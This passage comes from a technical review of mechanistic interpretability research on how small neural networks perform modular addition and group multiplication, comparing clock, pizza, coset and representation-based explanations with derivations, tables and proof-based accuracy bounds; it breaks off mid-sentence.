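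In models with a residual stream 128 numbers wide, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the attention rate rose. Wider models switched at higher rates. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the linear layers, whose capacity grows with width while each attention weight remains a single number. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, they obtained a pizza even with fully learned attention. It had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Learned attention therefore allows a clock but does not guarantee one. A pizza-like pattern also appeared early in the training of a clock and then faded.

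These results cover a minority of the trained models, because Zhong and colleagues kept only those in which each of the four main directions of the embedding is almost a pure wave. Of the one-layer models that solved the task, 34 per cent passed this filter, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of models with two to four layers. The researchers left the rest for future study.

### One abstract algorithm for both

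McCracken and colleagues argued in May 2025 that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. Their argument starts from what they call a simple neuron, which has one frequency and two preferred numbers, $s_A$ and $s_B$. Its pre-activation and its output weight for answer c are

$$\cos(w(a-s_A)) + \cos(w(b-s_B)), \qquad \beta\cos(w(c-s_A-s_B))$$

The neuron is most active when a and b are its preferred numbers, and it then raises the logit for their sum the most. It also responds to numbers close to the preferred ones on its circle. At k = 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 17 × 7 is one more than 2 × 59. A neuron that prefers 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52, and somewhat less to 14 and 45.

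McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In an exact coset, the neuron responds identically to every member. Modulo 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at any two numbers that differ by a multiple of 6.

The Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number by intersecting exact cosets. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. According to McCracken and colleagues, trained networks combine several frequencies to identify the right answer by intersecting approximate cosets.

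McCracken and colleagues estimate that about $\ln n$ random frequencies of equal strength are enough, with probability one half, for the right answer to lead every other by 0.156 per frequency. For n = 113, this predicts 4.7 frequencies, and the adding model has five. The estimate is heuristic because it approximates each cosine by a parabola around its peak. They also trained transformers of both kinds with moduli up to 4,013, and MLPs with moduli up to 4,999. Across all of these models, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

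The experiments by McCracken and colleagues also bear on why the adding model has so few frequencies when the networks of He and colleagues keep all of them. MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned about n/2 frequencies, but only a handful when given a trainable embedding matrix or a second hidden layer. Sparsity therefore does not require self-attention, which Manir and Rupa suggested as the cause. McCracken and colleagues do not know why either addition reduces the number of frequencies.

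McCracken and colleagues' answer to Zhong and colleagues is weaker than its title suggests. Their central theorem states that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but as they note in the proof, this is true of any sinusoidal function. The theorem therefore holds for both clocks and pizzas and cannot show that they are the same at a finer level. McCracken and colleagues concede that very different clock and pizza circuits can compute the features. They unify how a network combines frequencies, whereas the earlier distinction concerned what happens within one frequency.

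They also claim to explain the embeddings that do not look like circles. In an MLP that adds modulo 91, plotting two directions gave a circle when their frequencies matched and a more complicated curve when they differed. This explanation cannot account for most of the models that Zhong and colleagues excluded, because their filter scores each direction separately and would accept two pure waves of different frequencies.

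### Discs, tori and the phases of neurons

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. Their case rests on the phases of simple neurons. With phases $\phi$ and $\phi'$ for the two inputs, the pre-activation is

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi') = 2\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}+\tfrac{\phi-\phi'}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\tfrac{\phi+\phi'}{2}\Big)$$

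If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the first factor is the same as in the pizza algorithm. All neurons of that frequency then respond weakly to the same pairs, and their inputs form a two-dimensional disc. If the phases are independent, different neurons respond weakly to different pairs. The inputs then form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions, with one angle for a and another for b.

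Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four kinds, all with modulus 59. Two are the transformers with constant and learned attention. The other two have no attention: one adds the embeddings before the neurons and the other concatenates them, so that each neuron has separate weights for a and b. For every neuron, they recorded the input pair that activates it most, which has a = b if the phases are equal. They compared the resulting distributions by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero for identical distributions, and applied the same distance to the two older measures:

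| Kinds compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Concatenated embeddings and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Concatenated embeddings and learned attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

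The two transformers are the closest pair in every column. (A figure caption in the paper gives 0.024 instead of 0.034 for the first entry.) A further test on 100 networks of each kind counted the holes in the shape that the inputs form. At the first layer, this shape was mostly a disc in both transformers and in the network with added embeddings, and a torus in the one with concatenated embeddings.

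The theorem cannot rule out a clock, because it assumes additive pre-activations, which a clock would not have. The evidence against a clock is the observation that first-layer neurons receive almost purely additive inputs even when attention is learned. The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that the two transformers are very close under all measures, since the paper also describes the gradient symmetricity value of 0.775 as a very strong difference. The two kinds of transformer overlap on both older measures, so neither measure can classify every model, but they differ clearly on average.

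A model can have the logits of a clock without an attention layer that multiplies. The network with concatenated embeddings multiplies nothing before ReLU, yet it has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, like a clock. The formula for the pre-activation explains why. If the phase differences are spread evenly, the average of $|\cos(w(a-b)/2+\delta)|$ over all shifts $\delta$ is $2/\pi$ for every pair, so the logits do not depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues had already measured very high distance irrelevance in such a network.

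The name "clock" thus covers two claims. The first is that the logits do not depend on a − b, and learned attention does bring models closer to this on average. The second is that attention adds the angles before the neurons receive them, but the later evidence counts against this for all but a few neurons. The pizza remains a good description of models with constant attention, which nobody in this dispute contests.

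The two later papers also compare architectures rather than algorithms. They label every transformer with learned attention a clock, including any that Zhong and colleagues would have classified as pizzas. A mixture of both algorithms among these models would reduce the average difference.

The dispute has not changed the terms in common use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), on modular multiplication, cites the clock, pizza and unified accounts together. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which adapts the addition model to several artificial languages, still describes the original model as a clock.

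### Attention that retrieves the numbers to be added

Attention has a different use when the numbers are not given directly. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a transformer on sequences that first assign numbers to variables, such as b = 17, and then ask for a sum such as b + 19 modulo 59. There are 12 variables, and either or both terms in the sum can be variables. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and a single MLP after the second. It has no biases or layer normalisation.

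In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, and the "=" token attends to the two items to be added. If 17 is assigned to b and b is one of those items, the 17 and "=" positions then both contain information about b. In the second layer, the attention score between two positions is highest when they contain information about the same variable, so "=" attends to 17. If an item is already a number, "=" attends to it directly.

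After this retrieval, the MLP receives nearly the same input whether the sum contained variables or not. With $OV_2$ for the combined matrix $W_O W_V$ of the second layer, this input points in almost the same direction as $OV_2(a) + OV_2(b)$, the sum that a head with constant attention to the two numbers would write. Exoo and colleagues therefore isolated the circuit

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}\big(OV_2(a) + OV_2(b)\big)$$

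and ran it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It answered 99.94 per cent correctly, which means about two errors. Linear classifiers could not predict the model's output from activations before the MLP but could do so afterwards. The neuron that the paper plots has the pre-activation of a simple neuron, with frequency 11.

The transformer therefore contains a constant-attention model, even though its attention depends heavily on the tokens. The softmax selects which two numbers to add, but its weights do not need to vary with their values, and the neurons do the multiplication. This separation also helps the model generalise. Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30 per cent of the number pairs from training in every form, with or without variables, and the model answered 99.4 per cent of a test set of such cases correctly. It also answered 99.6 per cent correctly when variables appeared in positions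 where it had never seen them.

The model first learned to add plain numbers. Its accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply only around step 5,300, when the second layer began to match variables reliably. Until about step 14,500, it failed when the variable b came second in a sum, an order missing from the training data. The addition circuit already worked by then, and the remaining errors came from attending to the wrong number. The detailed analysis covers one training run. A second run went through similar stages at different times, but its late failure affected a different variable.

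## Splitting ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half

Zhong and colleagues worked out what the neurons of a constant-attention model compute by listing their outputs for every pair of numbers. Such a list is as long as the table of inputs and doesn't show how the neurons produce the outputs. Yip and colleagues looked for an explanation that a researcher could check from the weights, without running the model on every pair. Their main model adds modulo 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and has the same sizes as the adding model. It reads "a b =" and gives a and b an attention weight of one half each.

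### One matrix and one absolute value

For every number x,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{|x|}{2}$$

When x is positive, the two halves add up to x, and when x is negative, they cancel. In the linear half, x/2, no non-linear step separates the tokens from the logits, so all the matrices on the way multiply into one:

$$A = \tfrac14\, W_L W_{in} \sum_j W_O^j W_V^j W_E$$

One factor of 1/2 comes from the attention weights and the other from splitting the ReLU. Apart from constants, the linear half adds columns a and b of this 59 by 59 matrix to the logits, which Yip and colleagues write as A[:,a] + A[:,b]. This sum is a function of a plus a function of b, so the linear half cannot solve the task alone. Any product of a function of a and a function of b must come from the absolute-value half.

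Experiments in which He and colleagues replaced ReLU in their trained networks support this division. The square and many other functions worked, but accuracy fell almost to zero with $x$ or $x^3$, which both change sign when their input does. The functions that worked all have an even part, which stays the same when the input changes sign. The even part of ReLU is $|x|/2$.

### The phases of the neurons

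The main model uses the key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For a neuron with frequency k, let $w = 2\pi k/59$. Up to a positive scale factor, its pre-activation is approximately

$$\tfrac12\cos(wa+\phi_i)+\tfrac12\cos(wb+\phi_i) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the neuron's input phase. In most neurons, this one frequency explains more than 96 per cent of the variance of the pre-activation and more than 98 per cent of the variance of the outgoing weights. A single frequency is not inevitable, however. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training one isolated ReLU neuron on the task does not always produce it.

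The outgoing weight for answer c is proportional to $\cos(wc+\psi_i)$, and the output phase $\psi_i$ is almost exactly twice the input phase. At frequency 12, a straight line explains more than 99% of the variance in the plotted phases ($R^2 > 0.99$). He et al. later derived the same phase relationship from the training dynamics of their own networks.

The input phases also cover the whole circle. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and a standard deviation of 0.049. The phases are hardly more evenly spaced than chance, although Yip and colleagues call them roughly uniform. Points placed at random on a circle would also have gaps with a standard deviation about equal to their mean.

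### The sum over neurons as an integral

For a given pair of numbers, the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is the same in every neuron of one frequency. Suppose first that it is positive and leave it aside. With $\theta = w(a+b)/2$, each neuron then adds a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\theta+\phi_i)]\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$ to the logit of c. If there are many neurons and their phases cover the circle, the sum is close to an integral over all phases:

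$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\theta+\phi)]\,\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

To derive this, let $u = \theta+\phi$ and $\delta = w(a+b-c)$. Since $2\theta = w(a+b)$, the second factor becomes

$$\cos(2u-\delta) = \cos 2u\,\cos\delta + \sin 2u\,\sin\delta$$

The shift from $\phi$ to $u$ does not change an integral over a full circle. ReLU(cos u) has the same value at u and −u, while sin 2u changes sign, so the sine term integrates to zero. ReLU also removes the half of the circle where cos u is negative. What remains is

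$$\cos\delta\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos u\,\cos 2u\,du = \cos\delta\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\tfrac12(\cos u+\cos 3u)\,du = \cos\delta\,\big(1-\tfrac13\big) = \tfrac23\cos\delta$$

The linear half contributes nothing to this result. It replaces ReLU(cos u) with ½ cos u, and if we move half a circle from u to u + π, cos u changes sign while cos(2u − δ) stays the same. Neurons with opposite phases therefore cancel. In the absolute-value half they agree, because |cos u| has the same value at both points, so this half supplies the whole 2/3. (An appendix of the paper prints the results for the two halves the wrong way round.)

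The same symmetry also covers the case where $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is negative. A minus sign inside ReLU has the same effect as shifting every phase by half a circle, which leaves the integral unchanged. The logits therefore contain $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the pizza formula.

A real model has a finite number of neurons, so Yip and colleagues picture the sum as rectangles under a curve. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. To see how this works, take 12 neurons with evenly spaced phases, so that each rectangle has a width of π/6 ≈ 0.524, and let a = b = c = 0:

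| Phase | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height | Area of each rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.524 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.227 |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.131 |
| the other seven | 0 | varies | 0 | 0 |

With twelve neurons, the areas add up to 0.715, about 7 per cent above the exact integral of 0.667. For an answer a quarter turn away on the circle, the heights at 30° and −30° would have opposite signs, as would those at 60° and −60°, and the total would be exactly zero.

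The random-phase network in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* relies on a similar average over two independent phases per neuron, one for each input. Each neuron's output phase is the sum of these two.

### Measured errors and proven errors

Yip and colleagues measured the error of the rectangle approximation as a fraction of the integral's average size. An approximation that was always zero would have an error of 1. They also proved upper bounds on this error without enumerating the inputs. The last row of the table gives the result of applying their method to the integral of the whole ReLU, divided by that integral's typical size.

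| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound, absolute-value half | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Proven bound, ReLU not split | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The proof uses the fact that, for the absolute-value half, the curve's slope never exceeds 2. At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. Adding this up over all the rectangles bounds the total error, with a second term for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phase. The slope limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one calculation covers all inputs, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Checking each pair directly would require about 1.8 million neuron activations, 512 per pair.

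Without the split, the error bound at frequency 12 would be too loose to be useful. The linear half integrates to zero, so including it increases the possible error without contributing to the quantity being approximated. But the linear half reduces to a single matrix, so one can compute it exactly and apply the bound only to the absolute-value half.

Even with the split, the bounds are about 10 to 16 times larger than the measured errors. At frequency 12, mismatched output phases account for about 0.16 of the bound and the rectangles for about 0.54. With equal widths and perfect spacing, the rectangles would account for only about 0.1. In the trained model, some rectangles lie away from the phase at which their neuron samples the curve, and the proof bounds the error from each displacement using the curve's maximum slope. The proof also ignores the signs of the errors, although the error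 from too much width in one stretch partly cancels the error from too little in the next. Yip and colleagues do not know how to compute this cancellation efficiently. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty with the small errors in their QK circuits.

The cancellation is probably a result of training. With random phases and equal weights, 116 neurons would typically have an error of around 0.3. The measured error is 0.05, which suggests that training adjusted the weights to compensate for clusters and gaps in the phases.

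Yip and colleagues have proven that the integral describes the absolute-value half better than a formula that always gives zero, but none of these bounds guarantees that the model answers correctly. Neighbouring answers on a circle have nearly equal logits, so an error of 0.5 could easily change which answer has the highest logit. The bounds also leave out several small terms, such as the biases and the skip connection. Yip and colleagues list a complete bound on the logits as future work.

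### Results for 151 random seeds

Yip and colleagues trained another 150 models with different random seeds to test whether the main model is typical. In 100 of the 151 models, the main frequency of every neuron's input matches that of its outgoing weights. Another 27 have fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons.

The remaining checks cover only the 100 models without exceptions. In 78 of them, doubling the input phase predicts the output phase with an $R^2$ above 0.9 at every key frequency. Only 54 pass the test for even spacing, which requires the average gap between phases to exceed the standard deviation. Random phases would pass about as often, so this is not evidence of even spacing.

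These 100 models have 358 key frequencies, and all the measured errors are below 0.1 for 295 of these frequencies (82 per cent). The median bound in this group is 0.40 before scaling, compared with 0.85 for always answering zero. Yip and colleagues conclude that most trained models perform numerical integration. Their data support this for about two thirds of the models, since they did not calculate errors for the other 51.

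### Secondary frequencies

The integral produces the pizza formula, but the full logits of the main model fit the clock formula better:

| | Clock formula, $R^2$ | Pizza formula, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Absolute-value half only | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The absolute-value half is therefore almost exactly a pizza, and the linear half must make the logits look like a clock. It can do so because the neurons are not perfectly single-frequency. In about 84 per cent of neurons across all the seeds, the second-strongest frequency is double the main one. For example, neurons of frequency 12 also contain frequency 24. Neurons of frequency 22 also contain frequency 15, because double 22 is 44, which gives the same cosine as 15 modulo 59.

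The phase of the secondary wave is close to $2\phi_i + \pi$. If $\beta$ is its size relative to the main wave, it adds

$$-\beta\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi_i)$$

to the pre-activation. This wave goes around twice as $\phi_i$ goes around once, just as the outgoing weight $\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$ does. Neurons with opposite phases now agree in the linear half too, and the integral is no longer zero:

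$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\cos(w(a-b))\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = -\tfrac{\pi\beta}{2}\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the additive term that helps with pairs on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues attributed it to companion circles. Here it is part of the matrix A.

A small secondary wave is enough. Suppose this term is 0.37 times as large as the pizza term. The combined factor in front of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ then varies much less than the pizza's own factor:

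| Pizza factor, $\lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined factor | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Logits of this form would have an $R^2$ of about 0.985 with the clock formula and 0.86 with the pizza formula, close to the measured values. This requires a $\beta$ of about 0.16, so the secondary wave would make up only about 2.4 per cent of the variance of the pre-activations, which is compatible with the main frequency explaining more than 96 per cent.

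A good fit to the clock formula is therefore weak evidence about which circuit a model uses. The adding model's logits fit the formula better than a pure pizza's would, but a pizza with an additive correction could fit equally well without any multiplication in the attention layer.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

Modular addition is the operation of one kind of group, and researchers have disagreed about how ReLU networks multiply elements of other groups. The main test case is $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The order of two shuffles matters, so the networks have separate embeddings for the left and right inputs. The networks have no attention, and their single layer of ReLU neurons receives a function of the left input plus a function of the right input.

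*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed an explanation based on representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ so that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle $wa$, whose entries are cosines and sines. Each frequency is a separate irreducible representation, one that cannot be split into smaller ones. In their algorithm, the embeddings store $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, and the neurons multiply them. The output matrix then computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$ for every answer $z$, and this trace is highest at $z = xy$.

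In their main network for $S_5$, two representations explain 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. One is the sign, which is 1 if the shuffle consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. The other, called the standard representation, uses 4 by 4 matrices. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, $\rho(xy)$ accounts for only 11.3 per cent of the variance, but removing it raises the loss from $2.38 \cdot 10^{-6}$ to 7.55.

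The weak point of this account is the multiplication. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda work out how ReLU does it only for one-dimensional representations. For two signs s and t,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s) = |s-t| = 1 - st$$

so an absolute value supplies the product here too. For 4 by 4 matrices, they show that the product is present in the neurons but not how it arises.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and rejected this explanation. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices. Instead, a neuron's response to each input takes only a few values, and each value belongs to one coset. For example, the shuffles that move card 1 to the same place form a coset.

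One neuron helps detect whether two shuffles together move card 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place, and the second moves the card in a certain place to place 5. If the two places are the same, card 1 ends up in place 5. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places for one shuffle and the negatives of these values for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the places match. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but a partner neuron with all signs reversed is active for those sums, so together the two neurons compute an absolute value. When either neuron is active, the output matrix raises the logits of the answers that do not move card 1 to place 5. The 25 combinations of a card and a place are enough to identify every shuffle.

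Stander and colleagues tested this by altering 128 trained networks. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed the sign of both inputs to the neurons, but fell to zero when they reversed only one. When they replaced ReLU with |x|, the average loss fell from $1.97 \cdot 10^{-6}$ to $3.69 \cdot 10^{-13}$. They consider this drop a strange property that the representation account does not predict.

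The ReLU split helps explain the drop in loss. Replacing ReLU with |x| removes the linear half and doubles the absolute-value half. If the linear half matters little, the differences between logits roughly double, which alone is enough to reduce a loss of $10^{-6}$ to around $10^{-12}$ or lower. The test therefore shows that the network relies mainly on the absolute values, but it doesn't distinguish between the coset and representation explanations.

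### Testing both explanations with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that accounts for both sets of observations. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors, $b$ and $b'$, from a small set that the matrices of a representation only permute. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle of the cards shuffles the vectors. With a fixed vector $q$ that all the neurons share, the logit of answer z is

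$$f(z) = -\sum_{b,b'} \big(b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top\rho(x)\,q - q^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big]$$

Since $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ only permute the vectors, the sum can run over the permuted vectors instead:

$$f(z) = -\sum_{b,b'} \big(b^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[q^\top(b-b')\big]$$

The inputs now appear only in $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity when z is the right answer.

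A numerical example shows why the right answer gets the highest total. Suppose the five vectors have length 1, so that the dot product of two different ones is −1/4, and their dot products with $q$ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as in the coset example. For the right answer, the terms with $b = b'$ vanish because the input to ReLU is zero, and the others add up to 10. For a wrong answer where $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ swaps the vectors with the values 4 and 2, one term changes from +2/4 to −2, so the total is 7.5. Every wrong answer has a lower total for the same reason, since any permutation other than the identity must move at least one vector to a higher value.

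Each earlier paper had therefore found one property of the same neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that if a function of one input lies within a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets, it must come from such a set of vectors. Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one of the same dimension. The standard representation needs 5 vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

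To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, as Gross and colleagues had done for the task of finding the largest of several numbers. They first build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. Because of symmetry, running it on one pair of inputs gives the correct answer's lead on all 14,400 pairs. They then bound the difference between the logits of the idealised and trained networks, and count a pair as correct if the lead exceeds that bound.

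They applied the proofs to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The proof that uses cosets alone could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any network.

A guarantee of zero does not refute the coset explanation. The tests by Stander and colleagues do not confirm it either, because Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the tests on a network to which the explanation could not apply.

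The new explanation also gave a guarantee of zero for about half the networks, and inspection often showed why. In 45 networks, either $q$ differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum as a numerical integral, like the pizza models. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks have both of the properties that the earlier papers described, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed the gap. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general test because they measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

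Later work studies how training arrives at these solutions and how widely they apply. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory of how networks learn irreducible representations of arbitrary finite groups. The representations a particular network uses still vary with the random seed, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers find out which ones only after training.

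*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examines transformers trained on multiplication modulo n, which is not a group because some numbers have no inverse. For instance, no number multiplied by 2 gives 1 modulo 6. The paper divides the inputs into separate classes and finds that waves and inverses defined within each class explain a substantial part of the embeddings and logits.

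## Networks whose activation is a product instead of ReLU

ReLU yields the products needed for modular addition only indirectly, through its absolute-value part, and they appear only in an integral over many neurons. If the activation function is a square or a product, expanding the expression gives these products directly. The whole MLP is then a polynomial in its inputs, and every coefficient can be computed from the weights without running the network.

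### Cosine weights that solve modular addition

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Andrey Gromov studied a network with one hidden layer, no attention and no biases. Each neuron has a weight for every possible value of a and another for every possible value of b. It adds the two weights that match the input and squares the sum. A second matrix turns the squares into P logits.

Gromov found explicit weights for this network. In a neuron of frequency k, with $w = 2\pi k/P$, the weights for the first number, the second number and the answer are

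$$\cos(wa+\phi), \qquad \cos(wb+\phi'), \qquad \cos(wc+\phi+\phi')$$

The neurons cover all the frequencies, and each neuron has its own random phases $\phi$ and $\phi'$. The output phase is always the sum of the two input phases. Squaring the sum of the first two weights gives

$$1+\tfrac12\cos(2wa+2\phi)+\tfrac12\cos(2wb+2\phi')+\cos(w(a-b)+\phi-\phi')+\cos(w(a+b)+\phi+\phi')$$

Only the last wave depends on a + b. Multiplied by the output weight, it becomes

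$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b+c)+2\phi+2\phi')$$

The phases cancel in the first of these terms, so neurons of the same frequency all contribute the same wave. Every other term still contains a random phase and is as likely to be positive as negative. Across N neurons, the useful terms add up to N/2 at the right answer and to almost nothing at the others. The unwanted terms of one neuron have a combined variance of about 1, so their total across N neurons is typically about $\sqrt N$. With 100 neurons, the useful total is 50 and the unwanted total is about 10. With 10,000 neurons, they are 5,000 and about 100. The formula is therefore approximate and becomes more accurate with width, although extra neurons only repeat the same frequencies.

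The two input phases must be independent. If they were equal in every neuron, the phase would also cancel in $\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))$ and in the matching term for b. These terms are the false peaks that He and colleagues derived for networks whose neurons receive the sum of two embeddings.

The same construction works for any task of the form $F(f(a)+g(b))$ modulo P if $F$ is invertible, because a table of weights can store the wave's value at $f(a)$ instead of at $a$. Accuracy is 100 per cent for $a^2+b^2$ but only about 50 per cent for $(a+b)^2$, because a number and its negative have the same square. Gromov had no formula for weights that compute $a^3+ab^2+b$, and trained networks never got more than 1 per cent of unseen pairs right on that task.

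### How closely trained networks follow the formula

Gromov trained such networks with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, an optimiser that includes weight decay. With both, the input phases minus the output phase clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW. Gromov measured how close the weights were to single waves using the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a neuron's normalised Fourier coefficients. This ratio rose sharply when the network began to generalise, but levelled off below the formula's value, so some noise remained in the weights.

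Trained networks still reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula gives, probably because training can choose phases that cancel better than random ones. He and colleagues found signs of this in their ReLU networks. The averages of $\cos(m\phi)$ and $\sin(m\phi)$ were close to zero for m from 1 to 4 within the frequency group they plotted. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar periodic weights in a network that adds four numbers modulo 11.

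Yip and colleagues object that Gromov showed only that the weights are roughly single-frequency, which does not establish that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Frequencies alone are indeed weak evidence, because if the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, the useful terms would cancel along with the unwanted ones. But Yip and colleagues leave out Gromov's phase measurements, which address this point. A stronger test would be to replace the trained weights with the closest cosines and measure accuracy, much as Nanda and colleagues did with their neurons' activations.

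A theorem also gives a reason to expect these weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) considers networks that maximise their margin, the smallest lead the right answer has over a wrong one, for weights of a given size. In the version of the theorem given by *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), any such network with squared activations and at least 4(P − 1) neurons has a single frequency in each neuron, obeys the phase condition and uses every frequency. For P = 97, this requires at least 384 neurons. The theorem describes the best solution and does not prove that ordinary training finds it. He et al. note that the analysis relies on a non-standard penalty on the weights.

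Gromov also used the formula's weights in networks with other activation functions. The ReLU networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy but had to be wider, and the GELU networks had to be very wide. Gromov has no proof for these cases. A weaker signal would explain the extra width. Waves in a + b make up 40 per cent of the variance of the squared neuron above, compared with about 11 per cent for the idealised ReLU neuron, so a ReLU network has more unwanted output to cancel.

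### Interaction matrices and their eigenvectors

A squared neuron multiplies a weighted sum by itself, while a bilinear neuron multiplies two different weighted sums, $(w_h^\top x)(v_h^\top x)$. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear neurons to extend the framework of Elhage and colleagues to models with MLPs. Many current language models use a similar layer, SwiGLU, which differs from a bilinear layer in passing one of the two sums through a smooth activation function before the multiplication.

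Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to analyse these layers one output at a time. Suppose neuron $h$ contributes to the chosen output with weight $m_h$. If the output is a logit, $m_h$ is an entry of the neuron-logit map $W_L$. Then

$$\text{output} = \sum_h m_h\,(w_h^\top x)(v_h^\top x) = x^\top\Big(\sum_h m_h\,w_h v_h^\top\Big)x$$

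The same $x$ stands on both sides of the matrix. For any matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$, the number $x^\top A x$ equals its own negative and is therefore zero. We can remove this antisymmetric part by averaging the matrix with its transpose, which gives the interaction matrix

$$Q = \tfrac12\sum_h m_h\,(w_h v_h^\top + v_h w_h^\top)$$

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1, so

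$$\text{output} = x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2$$

Every output of the layer is thus a weighted sum of squares, with no interactions between different eigenvectors. Appending a constant 1 to the input allows the same form to include biases.

For a small example, take one neuron with $w = (1,2)$, $v = (2,1)$ and $m = 1$:

$$w v^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}2&2.5\\2.5&2\end{pmatrix}$$

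The eigenvalues of $Q$ are 4.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The neuron's output is therefore

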